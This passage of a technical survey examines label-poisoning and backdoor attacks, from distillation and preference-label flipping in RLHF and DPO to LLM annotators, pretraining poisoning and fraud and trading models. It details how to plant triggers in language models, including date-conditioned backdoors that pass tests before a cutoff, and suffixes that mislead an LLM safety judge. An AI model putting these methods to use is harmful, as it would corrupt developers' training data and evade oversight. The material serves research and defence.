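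In this experiment, the student received the optimised labels directly. An attacker who runs a teacher as an online service could return such labels for images they had seen in advance. An attacker who publishes a teacher for others to download would also have to train it to produce these labels, which is harder.

Wang and Zhao (2025) address this second case in *BackWeak*. They suggest that an ordinary backdoor fails to pass to students because the teacher learns it separately from its main task, so the teacher's outputs on clean images show almost no sign of it. Their attacker fine-tunes a clean teacher on triggered images in very small steps, so the backdoor slightly affects the teacher's other outputs. They report high trigger success rates in students whose design and training data the attacker did not know, as long as the attacker's data came from a similar source.

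Wang and Zhao also criticise earlier attacks on distillation for using triggers strong enough to fool a clean network. Such a trigger works whether or not anyone has poisoned the teacher, so its success is poor evidence of a backdoor. They require a trigger to have almost no effect on a clean model. For example, it may raise the share of inputs assigned to the target class by no more than ten percentage points.

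Language models show the same pattern. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, tested six teacher models with known backdoors that made them answer harmful requests. The triggers worked 10% to 93% of the time on the teachers but less than 6% of the time on students trained with ordinary instructions. Most of the triggers used rare words that hardly ever appeared in those instructions, so the students had little chance to learn them.

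The researchers then built triggers from several common words that rarely appear together. Each word alone slightly shifts the teacher's next-word probabilities, and a student trained to match those probabilities learns the shift. When all the words appeared together, up to about 60% of the students' answers were harmful, compared with roughly 10% to 20% for students of a clean teacher. The attack worked best when the attacker had guessed which public dataset the student's developer would use, but it often worked with other datasets too.

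*How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, 2025) shows that a student model can be given a backdoor even when its teacher is clean. The attack alters the images, so it is not label poisoning.

### Triggers that the data already contain

FLIP starts from an arbitrary trigger and searches for labels that will train a model to respond to it. An attacker can also look for a feature already in the data that would make a good trigger. For example, about one in a hundred fraudulent payments in a bank's records may end in 37 cents. If there are enough of these payments for a network to learn from, relabelling them as legitimate could teach it to treat payments with that ending as safe.

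*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* applies this idea to photographs that each have a single label. The attacker scores each image by taking a sum, with fixed weights, of the pixels in a small square in its bottom right corner. They then relabel the highest-scoring images as the target class. With a budget of 1%, they relabel the top 1% of images. The score is simple enough for a network to learn easily. To activate the backdoor, the attacker makes small changes to the corner of a new image until its score passes the threshold used for relabeling.

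Ordinary inputs also set off a natural trigger. If 5% of the training images have the feature, about 5% of new images will have it too, and a network that has learned the rule will misclassify most of them. Changing more labels therefore strengthens the backdoor but lowers clean accuracy by roughly the percentage of labels changed. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the corner method succeeded less than half the time even on CIFAR-10.

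Xu and colleagues reduce the number of labels an attacker must change by searching for a feature that a network can learn from very few examples. They train a generator, a network that rewrites an image in two versions, with and without a feature. A second network learns to tell the two versions apart, which favours a conspicuous feature. A third penalises images that look unlike real ones, so that the feature is one found in the training data. The search also takes each image's true class into account, to avoid features that the victim's network uses for its normal task. Background colour is one suitable feature. The second network then ranks the real training images by how clearly they show the feature, and the attacker relabels the highest-ranked ones.

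Averaged over six datasets, flipping 0.5% of the labels gave a trigger success rate of 92.1% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points. Flipping 0.1% of the labels, or 50 labels, gave a success rate of 98.5% in one test on CIFAR-10 but only 45.9% on CIFAR-100. The attack also requires access to less of the data than FLIP does. With access to 10% of the training images, it reached 90.3% on CIFAR-10 and 68.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 20.4% and 1.3% for FLIP.

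The generator rewrites the whole image, so Wang and Zhao's question of whether the rewritten images would fool a clean model applies here too. Xu and colleagues tested this for a task in which the model predicts a number. On rewritten images, a clean model's outputs had a mean squared distance of 0.296 from the attacker's chosen value, compared with 0.029 for a model trained with 1% of the labels poisoned. The false labels therefore produced most of the effect, at least in that task.

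### Placing the trigger

The attacks also differ in how hard it is to present the trigger to the trained model. FLIP's stripes have to reach the network nearly intact, which is simple when uploading a file but much harder in front of a camera. In the attack by Xu and colleagues, the attacker must first pass each image through the generator, but the trigger still worked at least 98% of the time after the researchers compressed, recoloured or distorted the images. Chen and colleagues use combinations of objects as triggers, so the attacker needs no digital access but has to arrange a real scene.

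An attacker controls only part of a payment model's input. A fraudster can choose the amount, the merchant and the hour of a purchase, but not the cardholder's past spending or the distance from the last genuine purchase. A usable trigger would need to be made of details that the fraudster can set and that the bank passes to its model unchanged. For example, if the bank rounds amounts to the nearest dollar, a trigger based on amounts ending in 37 cents is lost before the model receives the payment.

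## When the labels are human preferences or another model's judgements

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. This text has no labels for an attacker to flip. Developers add labels later, when they turn the model into an assistant. They fine-tune it on sample questions with good answers, then collect preferences. An annotator, who may be a person or another language model, reads a prompt with two answers and records which is better. Some annotators instead rate each answer on a scale. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) turned such ratings into preference pairs by matching the answer with the highest total rating against another picked at random.

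Flipping a preference label swaps the winner and the loser but leaves the text unchanged. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out that even manual screening can't reliably find such flips, because preferences have no correct answer to check against. An unusual label may reflect an honest minority opinion.

### What reversed comparisons do to a reward model

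In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the preferences to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score r. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The reward model usually follows the Bradley-Terry formula,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the function that turned a fraud score into a probability. If A wins a share q of the comparisons, training settles where σ of the gap equals q, so

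r(A) − r(B) = ln(q / (1 − q)).

Suppose a bank is training an assistant, and annotators compare answers about high-interest loans. Type A answers explain the risks and type B answers omit them. Annotators prefer A in 90% of comparisons, which gives a gap of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. An attacker then reverses a random 20% of the comparisons on this topic. A now wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of them, and the gap falls to 1.05. If the attacker instead reverses the same number of comparisons but chooses only ones that A had won, A's share falls to 70% and the gap to 0.85.

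| Share preferring A | Gap before the attack | 20% reversed at random | 20% reversed, all against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.35 | 1.32 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0 |

If loans are the subject of 1% of all comparisons, the attacker has changed only 0.2% of the labels. Yet A still scores higher than B wherever annotators largely agreed, so the assistant may go on explaining the risks. In theory, RLHF multiplies the original model's odds of giving A rather than B by e^(gap/τ), where τ controls how closely the trained model must stay to the original. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) uses τ = 0.1. At that value, a gap of 1.05 would still favour A by more than 30,000 to 1, while a gap of −0.2 would favour B by about 7 to 1. Real training stops well short of these extremes, but the calculation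 suggests that an attack is more effective if it reverses the gap than if it only shrinks it. Reversing the gap requires changing more than 40% of the topic's comparisons where 90% of annotators prefer A, and just over 20% where 70% do.

Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. Kusaka and colleagues note that DPO's ideal result is the same as RLHF's, so the calculation also applies to DPO.

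*LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes an attacker well placed to reverse preference labels: a training platform that searches a customer's preference data for one topic and reverses some or all of the labels it finds. In the pipeline that *Best-of-Venom* (2024) describes, developers fine-tune the language model on the preferred answers before they use the reward model, so a reversed label can train the language model to imitate a bad answer and the reward model to score it highly.

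### Experiments on preference labels

Wu and colleagues promoted a single answer by flipping very few labels. They trained a reward model based on the language model LLaMA-7B on about 30,000 pairs of answers compared for harmfulness. Their target was the answer that a clean model gave the lowest reward. They flipped the labels on the pairs whose losing answer was most similar to the target. With 0.3% of the labels flipped, or about 90, the attack succeeded 100% of the time, meaning that no answer in the comparison scored higher than the target. The researchers explain that prompts and answers recur throughout this dataset, so an attacker can find many near-copies of the target to promote.

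They also trained a language model with the poisoned rewards. It gave a randomly chosen target answer 93% of the time with 1% of labels flipped and 99% of the time with 5%, compared with less than 1% without an attack. These figures come from a single run. In the same paper, attacks on reward models for simulated robots were less successful. With 10% of labels flipped, they succeeded about 90% of the time for one robot but only slightly more than half the time for two others. The language task's extreme vulnerability may therefore be largely due to its repetitive data.

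Some preference attacks plant a backdoor. *RLHFPoison* (2023), which also appeared as *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, flipped labels to mark the longer answer as preferred whenever the question began with "How". The poisoned model then gave longer answers than a clean model to 70% of such questions and to 54% of other prompts, where 50% would mean no difference. The effect is modest, but the attacker only had to change labels because the trigger word was already in the data.

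Most of the stronger backdoor results involve altered prompts. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) attacked DPO on three models of about seven billion parameters, using 42,537 preference pairs about harmlessness. They added a trigger to the end of some prompts and flipped the corresponding labels. They chose the pairs by training a clean model and taking those on which it most strongly favoured the winning answer, so that the flipped labels would contradict it most.

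With 0.5% of the pairs chosen this way, about 212, Llama 2 gave answers to triggered prompts that GPT-4 rated 3.42 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. Random selection of the same number of pairs gave 2.26, and it took 4% of the pairs to reach 3.43. The attack was far less efficient without a trigger. On Mistral, one of the other two models, flipping a chosen 25% of the labels had about the same effect as flipping a random 50%. The top 0.5% of pairs for Llama 2 barely overlapped with those for the other two models, so an attacker who used the wrong surrogate would lose much of the advantage over random selection.

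Fu and colleagues tested 22 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. One of their two attacks rewrites the preferred answers to mention a brand or a politician, so it poisons the text rather than the labels. The other adds the question "What do you think?" to 5% of the prompts and swaps the two answers' labels, so that the answer that is worse in one respect is marked as preferred. It favours pairs of similar overall quality, in which a swap is harder to notice. A separate reward model then scores the trained model's answers. The table shows by how many points the trigger lowered the scores of the Qwen-2.5 models, compared with clean models of the same size.

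| Parameters | Helpfulness | Truthfulness | Honesty | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 35.7 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 27.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 43.3 | 8.6 | 3.2 | 38.2 |
| 3 billion | 48.4 | 16.7 | 4.2 | 40.3 |
| 7 billion | 49.6 | 11.5 | 8.4 | 41.0 |
| 14 billion | 53.1 | 19.6 | 11.6 | 39.2 |
| 32 billion | 55.8 | 20.1 | 10.5 | 47.5 |

Without the trigger, the poisoned models typically scored within two points of clean ones. The larger models lost more, though partly because they started with higher scores. From both attacks together, Fu and colleagues conclude more cautiously that size doesn't reliably protect a model and that its effect varies between model families.

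In another test, they added the current year to every prompt and poisoned only the prompts dated 2024 or 2025. Llama-3-8B scored about 63 for helpfulness on prompts dated 2020 to 2023, but 27 on those dated 2024. It also scored 28 on prompts dated 2026 and 32 on those dated 2027, although neither year appeared in its preference data. A poisoned model could therefore pass every test before a certain date and fail afterwards.

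Attackers can also skew preference data without falsifying any labels. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) studies public leaderboards that rank language models by users' votes between pairs of answers. It simulates a manipulator who submits prompts only in a favoured model's best language, adding up to 10,000 votes, or about 10% of the dataset. These votes can be honest and still bias the sample. If developers later reuse the prompts to test new models, those tests will also favour models similar to the manipulator's.

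### The smallest number of flips

These experiments show that certain budgets are enough, but not how much smaller a budget could be. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* derives a lower limit for a simplified form of DPO in which the model scores each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. In this setting a flip always shifts the gradient by the same vector, whatever the model's current parameters. The length of that vector is at most 2β, where β has the same role as τ above. Let g be the gradient of the clean loss at the parameters the attacker wants the model to have. Training will settle there only if the flips cancel g, so the attacker needs at least

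‖g‖ / (2β)

flips. If g has length 20 and β is 0.1, that makes 100. The true minimum may be much higher, because the available vectors seldom point in exactly the right direction, and finding the best combination is NP-hard.

The paper also gives conditions under which no set of K flips can succeed. One is that ‖g‖ exceeds √K times the spectral norm of the matrix of shift vectors. This norm measures how strongly the vectors can reinforce one another. In tests on up to 401 real preference pairs, the researchers set targets that they knew 10 or fewer flips could reach. The tests show that the search methods can recover such flips, but not how many a real attacker would need.

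Kusaka and colleagues start from an existing attack and look for one that has the same effect with fewer flipped labels. If a reward model computes its scores from n fixed features, the labels influence training only through n weighted sums. When a dataset has far more comparisons than features, many different sets of labels produce the same sums. Linear programming finds the one closest to the original labels, and rounding the result determines which labels to flip.

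The researchers applied their method to an attack that makes a model's answers longer by flipping 5% of the labels. On a dataset of 160,800 comparisons, the method reduced the number of flips by 20% to 30%, which still leaves more than 5,500. It also weakened the attack: answers from Llama-2-13B were 127% longer than a clean model's, down from 163% with all the flips, and for the smaller Phi-3.5-mini the increase fell from 55% to 27%. The reduction in flips was only 8% to 13% on a dataset of 73,907 comparisons, and there was none on a dataset of 3,820, which had fewer comparisons than features. Larger datasets therefore give the attacker more redundancy to exploit, but this attack still required thousands of flipped labels on them.

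### Language models as annotators

Developers increasingly have language models label data because people are slow and expensive. *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025) cites a test in which GPT-3.5 cost about a twentieth as much as hired annotators and outperformed them on four of five types of task.

A model that labels data can make fewer errors than people and still do more damage, because its errors are more alike. If three people label a message independently and each is wrong 10% of the time, their majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Asking the same model three times helps much less, since a model that misreads one kind of message will probably misread it every time. Similar messages then all get the same wrong label, which is the most harmful pattern under the local majority rule.

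Several studies have found such shared errors. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested three models on six labelling tasks with four kinds of prompt. Some models avoided labels for harmful content and others applied them too often, but all three softened strong political positions towards neutral. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) reviews evidence that language models favour longer answers and options listed earlier. The length bias, though unintentional, would push a model trained on their labels in the same direction as the attack that Kusaka and colleagues refined.

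A model's labels can also depend on how the developer writes the prompt. *Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025) changed the order of the options, rearranged the prompt, or asked the question in reverse. Every model it tested changed some of its labels, including one with 405 billion parameters. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) cites similar findings and adds that models often rely on surface cues when judging content such as hate speech. Anyone who can edit the labelling prompt therefore has some influence over every label the model produces.

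An outsider may be able to do the same through the item being labelled. A language model reads its instructions and the item as one stretch of text, so a message could contain an instruction to label it safe. This attack, called prompt injection, falls outside the strict definition of label poisoning because the attacker alters the input and the annotator produces the false label, but the developer still ends up with wrong labels.

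*FlipJev* (2026) tested this on Jev, a model that answers one fixed question about a text, such as whether an AI agent's actions were safe. Common injected instructions reversed none of its correct decisions in 10,240 paired tests. But an automated search that needed no access to the model's parameters found strings that, when added to the end of a text, could mislead the model on many different inputs. Resistance to common injections is therefore weak evidence that an annotator is safe.

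Besides corrupting individual labels, such a suffix could become a backdoor trigger. If thousands of harmful messages carry it and the annotator marks them all as safe, a classifier trained on those labels may learn to treat the suffix as a sign of safety. The risk resembles that of a poisoned teacher in distillation, except that the annotator has not been poisoned. A developer could reduce this risk by removing unusual strings before training.

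### A fixed count or a fixed share?

An October 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that one kind of poisoning attack does not require more corrupted examples as the dataset grows. Most poisoning papers give the attacker's budget as a percentage of the dataset, which implies that the number must grow. The study altered text rather than labels, so it did not test label poisoning.

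In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text per parameter, so larger models were trained on proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the ordinary ones. Each poisoned document had an ordinary opening, a trigger and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the models to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

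The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest one's. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

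Anthropic claims the finding only for simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened one of their backdoors. They did not test whether a backdoor planted during pretraining would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

A fixed count makes sense for this attack because clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so adding more of them doesn't show the model what should normally follow it. On an ordinary topic, the number of preference flips needed grows with the number of honest comparisons. In the loan example, the reward gap depends only on q, the share of comparisons that A wins, so ten times as many honest comparisons on loans would require ten times as many flips.

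Theory also suggests that the effect of preference poisoning depends on the share of the data poisoned. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) shows that an attacker who adds preference pairs needs a number proportional to the size of the original dataset. The lower bound of ‖g‖ / (2β) flips also normally grows with the dataset, because g is a sum over all the comparisons. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves that, with its defence, K flips among N comparisons can distort the average gradient only by an amount roughly proportional to K/N.

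As in other attacks on a group of inputs, however, success depends on the share of labels flipped among similar examples, so ten times as many comparisons about cooking would do little to protect the answers about loans. This may be why Wu and colleagues could promote one answer with about 90 flips. A company that adds new topics to its dataset could lower the percentage of the whole that an attacker must flip without making the attack harder.

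Pathmanathan and colleagues' results fit this account, since the attack worked with 0.5% of the pairs poisoned when a trigger was added but needed tens of per cent without one. But they used one dataset of fixed size, so the number of poisoned pairs and their share of the data rose together. Fu and colleagues varied the share of poisoned data from 0.01% to 5%, which has the same drawback. A direct test would keep the number of flipped preferences constant and add clean comparisons, first on the same topic and then on others.

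An attacker who can change only labels can't insert a new trigger into the text, so the count of 250 doesn't apply to them. They can use a trigger already in the data, such as questions that begin with "How", but a larger dataset will usually contain more of those questions with correct labels.

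## What experiments on trading, fraud and credit models show

Few researchers have tested label poisoning on financial models, and two of the most striking results are weaker than they first appear. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI in finance, bases its account of label poisoning on these two results. In one experiment, flipping labels made a profitable trading model lose money. In the other, flipping 5% of the labels on insurance claims cut a fraud model's recall almost in half, but the published figures contradict each other.

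### A trading model that lost money

Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models*, trained a small network to trade Google shares. They used daily prices from 2006 to 2018, with the years up to 2014 for training. Each input consisted of the day-to-day price changes over a 30-day window, labelled "buy" or "sell" depending on the price 14 days later. The network had two convolutional layers, which look for patterns across neighbouring days, followed by two ordinary layers.

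To choose which labels to flip, the researchers trained a clean network and simulated its trades on the training windows. They ranked the windows by profit, then swapped "buy" and "sell" on the least profitable 10%. They chose 10% because roughly that share of windows lost far more than the rest. The clean network loses money on a window when it trades the wrong way, so a network trained on the flipped label learns to treat the losing trade as correct.

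The clean network made $2,748 in the trading simulation, and the network trained on the flipped labels lost $915. Cross-entropy loss rose from 2.65 to 5.8, but accuracy fell only slightly.

In their survey, Zeng and colleagues write that flipping 10% of the labels in Gallagher and colleagues' experiment "increases losses by more than 130%". This figure almost certainly comes from the fall in profit, which was $3,663, or 133% of what the clean network earned. It can't be the rise in cross-entropy loss, which was 119%. Zeng and colleagues also write that the experiment covered returns on futures, but Gallagher and colleagues used only Google shares.

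### Why accuracy and money can part

Let dᵢ be +1 if the model buys and −1 if it sells, and let mᵢ be the change in price that follows. If the model trades one share each time, its profit over n trades is

Σ dᵢ mᵢ.

Reversing one correct decision always lowers accuracy by 1/n, but it lowers profit by 2|mᵢ|, which may be a few cents or hundreds of dollars. Suppose a model makes 100 trades, of which 90 gain or lose $10 and ten gain or lose $200. Reversing a correct decision lowers profit by $20 on one of the smaller trades and by $400 on one of the larger ones.

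| | Small trades right (of 90) | Large trades right (of 10) | Accuracy | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 50 | 7 | 57% | $900 |
| Poisoned model | 50 | 3 | 53% | −$700 |

The poisoned model gets only four more trades wrong, but all four are large. Gallagher and colleagues give the same explanation for their result, and add that their method makes this outcome more likely because it picks the least profitable windows instead of the least accurate ones. They expect the attack might also lower accuracy a lot in a model that predicts well, but such models are hard to build for share prices.

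Fraud and credit models have the same weakness. Recall counts a missed $50,000 transfer and a missed $5 purchase as one error each. To notice this kind of damage, a bank has to weight each error by the money at stake.

### How far to trust the trading result

The experiment covers one share and one split of the data into training and test years. The researchers did not flip a random 10% of the labels for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from choosing the windows by profit.

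Chance may also account for part of the change. For the other attacks in the same paper, Gallagher and colleagues used a second clean network of the same design. Its loss was 4.95, compared with 2.65 for the first, and they attribute this difference of 2.30 to the random weights with which each network starts. The attack raised the loss by 3.15. Separating the two effects would require repeated training runs, but the paper reports only one clean and one poisoned result.

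The clean networks were probably poor predictors too. A network that always gave "buy" and "sell" a 50% probability each would have a cross-entropy loss of about 0.69, if the researchers averaged the loss in the usual way. Both clean networks had much higher losses, so they must often have been confident and wrong. The $2,748 profit from one of them may have depended on a few large price moves.

The overlap between windows probably helped the attack. If the window moves forward one day at a time, neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 days. The least profitable windows would then come in runs, so the flipped labels would be clustered.

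The attack requires white-box knowledge and write access to the labels. The researchers reply that malicious employees and network breaches make such access a legitimate concern. A stronger objection is that the labels are computed from prices, so a trading firm with a trustworthy price record could recompute every label before training and find all the flips. Fraud labels cannot be checked this way because somebody has to judge each case.

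### An insurance-fraud result that does not add up

Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, used a million insurance claims labelled as fraudulent or genuine. Their fraud model was a random forest, so the result is not evidence about deep networks. The size of the attack is unclear because the paper gives it as 5% of the fraud labels in one passage and 5% of the labels in both classes in another. If fraud is rare, the second figure means many times more poisoned labels.

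The figures conflict as well. If a share π of the test claims is fraudulent, then

accuracy = π × recall + (1 − π) × (1 − false-positive rate).

For the poisoned model, this gives 0.745 = 0.47π + 0.972(1 − π), so π is about 45%. Out of 1,000 claims, 452 would be fraudulent. The model would catch about 213 of them and raise about 15 false alarms among the 548 genuine claims. Its precision would be 213 out of 228, or 93%, but the paper reports 38%.

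| | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.2% | 74.5% |
| Recall | 88% | 47% |
| False-positive rate | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| Share of fraud implied by these three | 20% | 45% |
| Precision implied by these three | 98% | 93% |
| Precision reported | 79% | 38% |

The share of fraudulent claims should be the same for models tested on the same claims, yet the implied share more than doubles. Calculating it from the reported precision, recall and false-positive rate also gives inconsistent shares, about 2% for the clean model and 3.5% for the poisoned one. The poisoned model's accuracy would then be about 95%, and the drop of more than 20 points would disappear. At least one of the published numbers must be wrong, and the paper doesn't give enough detail to tell which.

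The order of the steps may be one source of trouble. Kure and colleagues describe a workflow that poisons the labels before splitting the data into training and test sets, so the test labels may be wrong too. If 2% of claims are fraudulent and the researchers flipped 5% of all labels, even a perfect detector would have a measured recall of only 28%. Wrong test labels would not reconcile the figures in the table, but they could greatly lower measured recall with little harm to the model.

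A fall from 88% to 47% would also be surprising, because flipping 5% of labels at random leaves about 95% of the labels on similar claims correct. The exception would be if most flips changed "genuine" to "fraud", since fraud is rare and the false fraud labels could outnumber the real ones. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, a random forest performed almost as well when 20% of the labels on handwritten digits were wrong. The digit classes are similar in size, so this result is weaker evidence about rare fraud, but it suggests that random forests are not especially sensitive to wrong labels.

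Kure and colleagues also report that poisoning lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50, a deep image network, from 92.3% to 65.1% on CIFAR-10. They combined label flips with 500 images swapped between classes, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. They describe the attack as aimed at cats and dogs, which make up a fifth of the test images. Misclassifying every cat and dog would lower accuracy by at most 20 points, so the 27-point fall must include lower accuracy on other classes.

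Zeng and colleagues repeat the recall figures without this check. They also argue that random flips can do about as much damage as carefully chosen ones, with less computation. They compare a random forest on insurance claims, measured by recall, with a neural network on share prices, measured by profit. Neither study tested both kinds of flip on the same model.

### Random and chosen flips on card payments

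In *A Comparative Analysis of Backdoor and Label-Flipping Attacks on Credit Card Fraud*, Fashoto, Olamijuwon and colleagues (2025) compared random label flips, strategic label flips and a backdoor. They trained three models that each combine many decision trees (random forest, AdaBoost and XGBoost) on a public set of card payments from September 2013. They poisoned 5% of the fraudulent training examples and 15% of the legitimate ones.

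Strategic flips did the most harm. AdaBoost had the worst result, with its area under the precision-recall curve dropping to 0.62. This measure summarises precision across all levels of recall, so it doesn't depend on where the bank sets its threshold, and a perfect model scores 1. A random forest under the backdoor attack held up best, at 0.89. The study supports the view that the choice of labels matters in fraud detection, though only for tree-based models.

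The experiment also assumes that the attacker can change a very large number of labels. In a dataset with 1% fraud, flipping 15% of the legitimate labels and 5% of the fraud labels would leave about 16 false fraud labels for every true one. Few attackers could do this without somebody noticing the sudden increase in fraud. The researchers also balanced the two classes with SMOTE, a method that creates artificial examples of the rare class by blending similar real ones. If they flipped the labels first, SMOTE would have multiplied the false frauds along with the true ones. If they balanced the classes first, many of the flipped labels would belong to artificial payments.

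*Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance* (2025) argues that much research on card fraud overstates how well models work, and shows that even a very simple network can look impressive when the evaluation is flawed. It identifies four faults: vague descriptions of method, tests that ignore the order of payments in time, tuning that raises recall at the expense of precision, and leakage, in which information from the test set reaches the training set because the data were prepared in the wrong order. For example, a researcher who applies SMOTE before setting the test payments aside will train on artificial frauds blended partly from test frauds. These faults also affect attack studies, which measure damage against the clean model's score. If leakage has inflated that score, the measured damage may be too large or too small.

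### One million account applications

The Bank Account Fraud collection is a more suitable public dataset. It contains a million applications to open an account, each described by 30 features, and about 1.15% are fraudulent. *Fair-OBNC* (2024) and *GFLC* (2025) both add wrong labels to it to test methods of correcting them. The error rates depend on the applicant's age group, because the methods are meant to keep biased labels from producing unfair decisions. Neither study involves an attacker who searches for harmful label flips.

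*Fair-OBNC* compares errors in both classes, errors only among frauds, and errors only among legitimate applications. *GFLC* tests only errors in both classes, on the grounds that errors among legitimate applications alone lead to similar conclusions. The class sizes explain the similarity. If 5% of the labels in each class are wrong, 49,425 legitimate applications are labelled as fraud and only 575 frauds are labelled as legitimate. Almost 99% of the errors are therefore among legitimate applications, and fewer than one in five fraud labels is correct.

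Experiments with equal error rates are therefore a poor guide to what an attacker who wants to hide fraud could do. Such an attacker would flip only fraud labels, and could corrupt half of them by changing 0.6% of all labels. The scenario in *Fair-OBNC* with errors only among frauds is the closest to this attack, and would be closer if the flips were concentrated on one type of fraud instead of one age group.

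### Wrong labels in credit scoring

*How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment* (Maurino, 2025) tested ten common models on a public dataset of 32,581 loans, 21.8% of which ended in default. The study corrupted only the training data, which avoids the problem of false test labels. Separate runs introduced wrong labels, missing values, outliers, duplicates and random noise.

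Either 30% or 50% of the labels were wrong. If the errors are random, training on a large dataset should still work at 30%, which is below the majority rule's limit for two classes. No method can work at 50%, because the labels then contain no information about default. This reasoning does not cover an attacker who flips a few hundred well-chosen labels.

Maurino found that certain kinds of data error raised the F1 score of some models by up to 17%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are. The increase may be because models trained on few defaults tend to miss many defaults at the usual threshold. An error that makes a model flag more borrowers can then raise recall by more than it lowers precision, even if the model has learned less about who will default. Researchers who report one score at one threshold could therefore mistake a higher score for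 resilience to poisoning.

### Money laundering, where the true labels are unknown

Banks send the authorities reports of payments that look like money laundering, and these suspicious activity reports often serve as labels. *AMLgentex* (Östman, Callisen and colleagues, 2025) points out that many of the reports contain unverified or subjective suspicions and that confirmed cases are rare. Researchers who flip labels in real data would be adding errors to an unknown number of existing ones. They also couldn't measure the damage properly, because the test labels would have the same faults.

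Simulated data avoid this problem because the program that creates the accounts records which ones are used to launder money. Östman and colleagues, who include staff of the Swedish banks Handelsbanken and Swedbank, built such a simulator. Their public dataset covers 100,000 accounts at 12 institutions, and 1,850 of those accounts are involved in laundering. The software can add several kinds of wrong label, but the published experiments remove labels instead of flipping them.

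Every model did worse with fewer labels. Two graph neural networks, deep networks that combine each account's data with data on the accounts it deals with, did best, but performance was low even before any attack. With 60% of the labels available, average precision was about 0.15 at the levels of recall the researchers considered useful, so roughly 85 of every 100 alerts would be false. Flipped labels would probably do more harm than missing ones.

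Bergquist (2024) flipped labels in *Anti-Money Laundering with Unreliable Labels*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology. Bergquist used an earlier version of the simulator to create an easy, a medium and a hard dataset, and made 10% or 25% of the labels wrong. The errors depended on an account's class, its transaction pattern, or its neighbours. The last kind seems realistic, because an investigator who finds one launderer may suspect everybody who sent that person money. Bergquist concludes that graph networks were more robust to missing and wrong labels than classical models such as logistic regression.

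This is the closest to a direct test of label flips on deep models for financial crime. However, the label errors simulate mistakes, and a capable attacker might find flips that hurt a graph network more. It is uncertain whether published attacks can do so. *Pitfalls in Evaluating GNNs Under Label Poisoning Attacks* identifies five common faults in how researchers test such attacks on graph networks, and finds that in some settings the leading attacks did no better than random flips. A study that doesn't compare an attack with random flips could therefore attribute damage to the attacker's skill when random flips would have caused it too.

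### An attack measured in euros

In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues reject the idea of a fraudster who edits training labels. They argue that the bank assigns the labels, so the attacker can influence them only by submitting transactions. This objection is fair for outsiders but doesn't cover a bank's own investigators and database staff.

In one attack, a fraudster who controls victims' accounts creates transfers that resemble each victim's normal behaviour. The fraudster tests them on a stand-in model and submits those that pass as legitimate. If the bank's model also accepts a transfer, the bank adds it to the training data with the label "legitimate", which makes the next version of the model more likely to accept similar transfers. The fraudster can then increase the amounts. This is not label poisoning in the strict sense, because the fraudster adds new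 examples and the bank itself supplies the false labels.

The experiments used two anonymised datasets of legitimate transactions from real banks, with artificial frauds added. An attacker with full knowledge of the system stole up to €1 million from 30 victims without being noticed. When the attacker had partial or no knowledge, the bank detected the attack 55% to 91% of the time, but the attacker still stole between €41,995 and €388,342 on average. Some attacks lasted a couple of months.

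These amounts are more informative than accuracy, and the attacker's powers are more believable than in most studies. But the totals combine transfers accepted because of retraining with those the original model would have accepted anyway. They suggest how much a patient fraudster might steal, but don't show how much the false labels alone added.

### The experiments that are missing

The trading experiment and the arithmetic of unequal trades both indicate that a model's earnings can collapse while its accuracy barely changes. For card payments, strategic label flips can damage tree-based models more than random flips do. No study described here reliably estimates how a few chosen flips would affect a deep network that detects fraud or approves loans.

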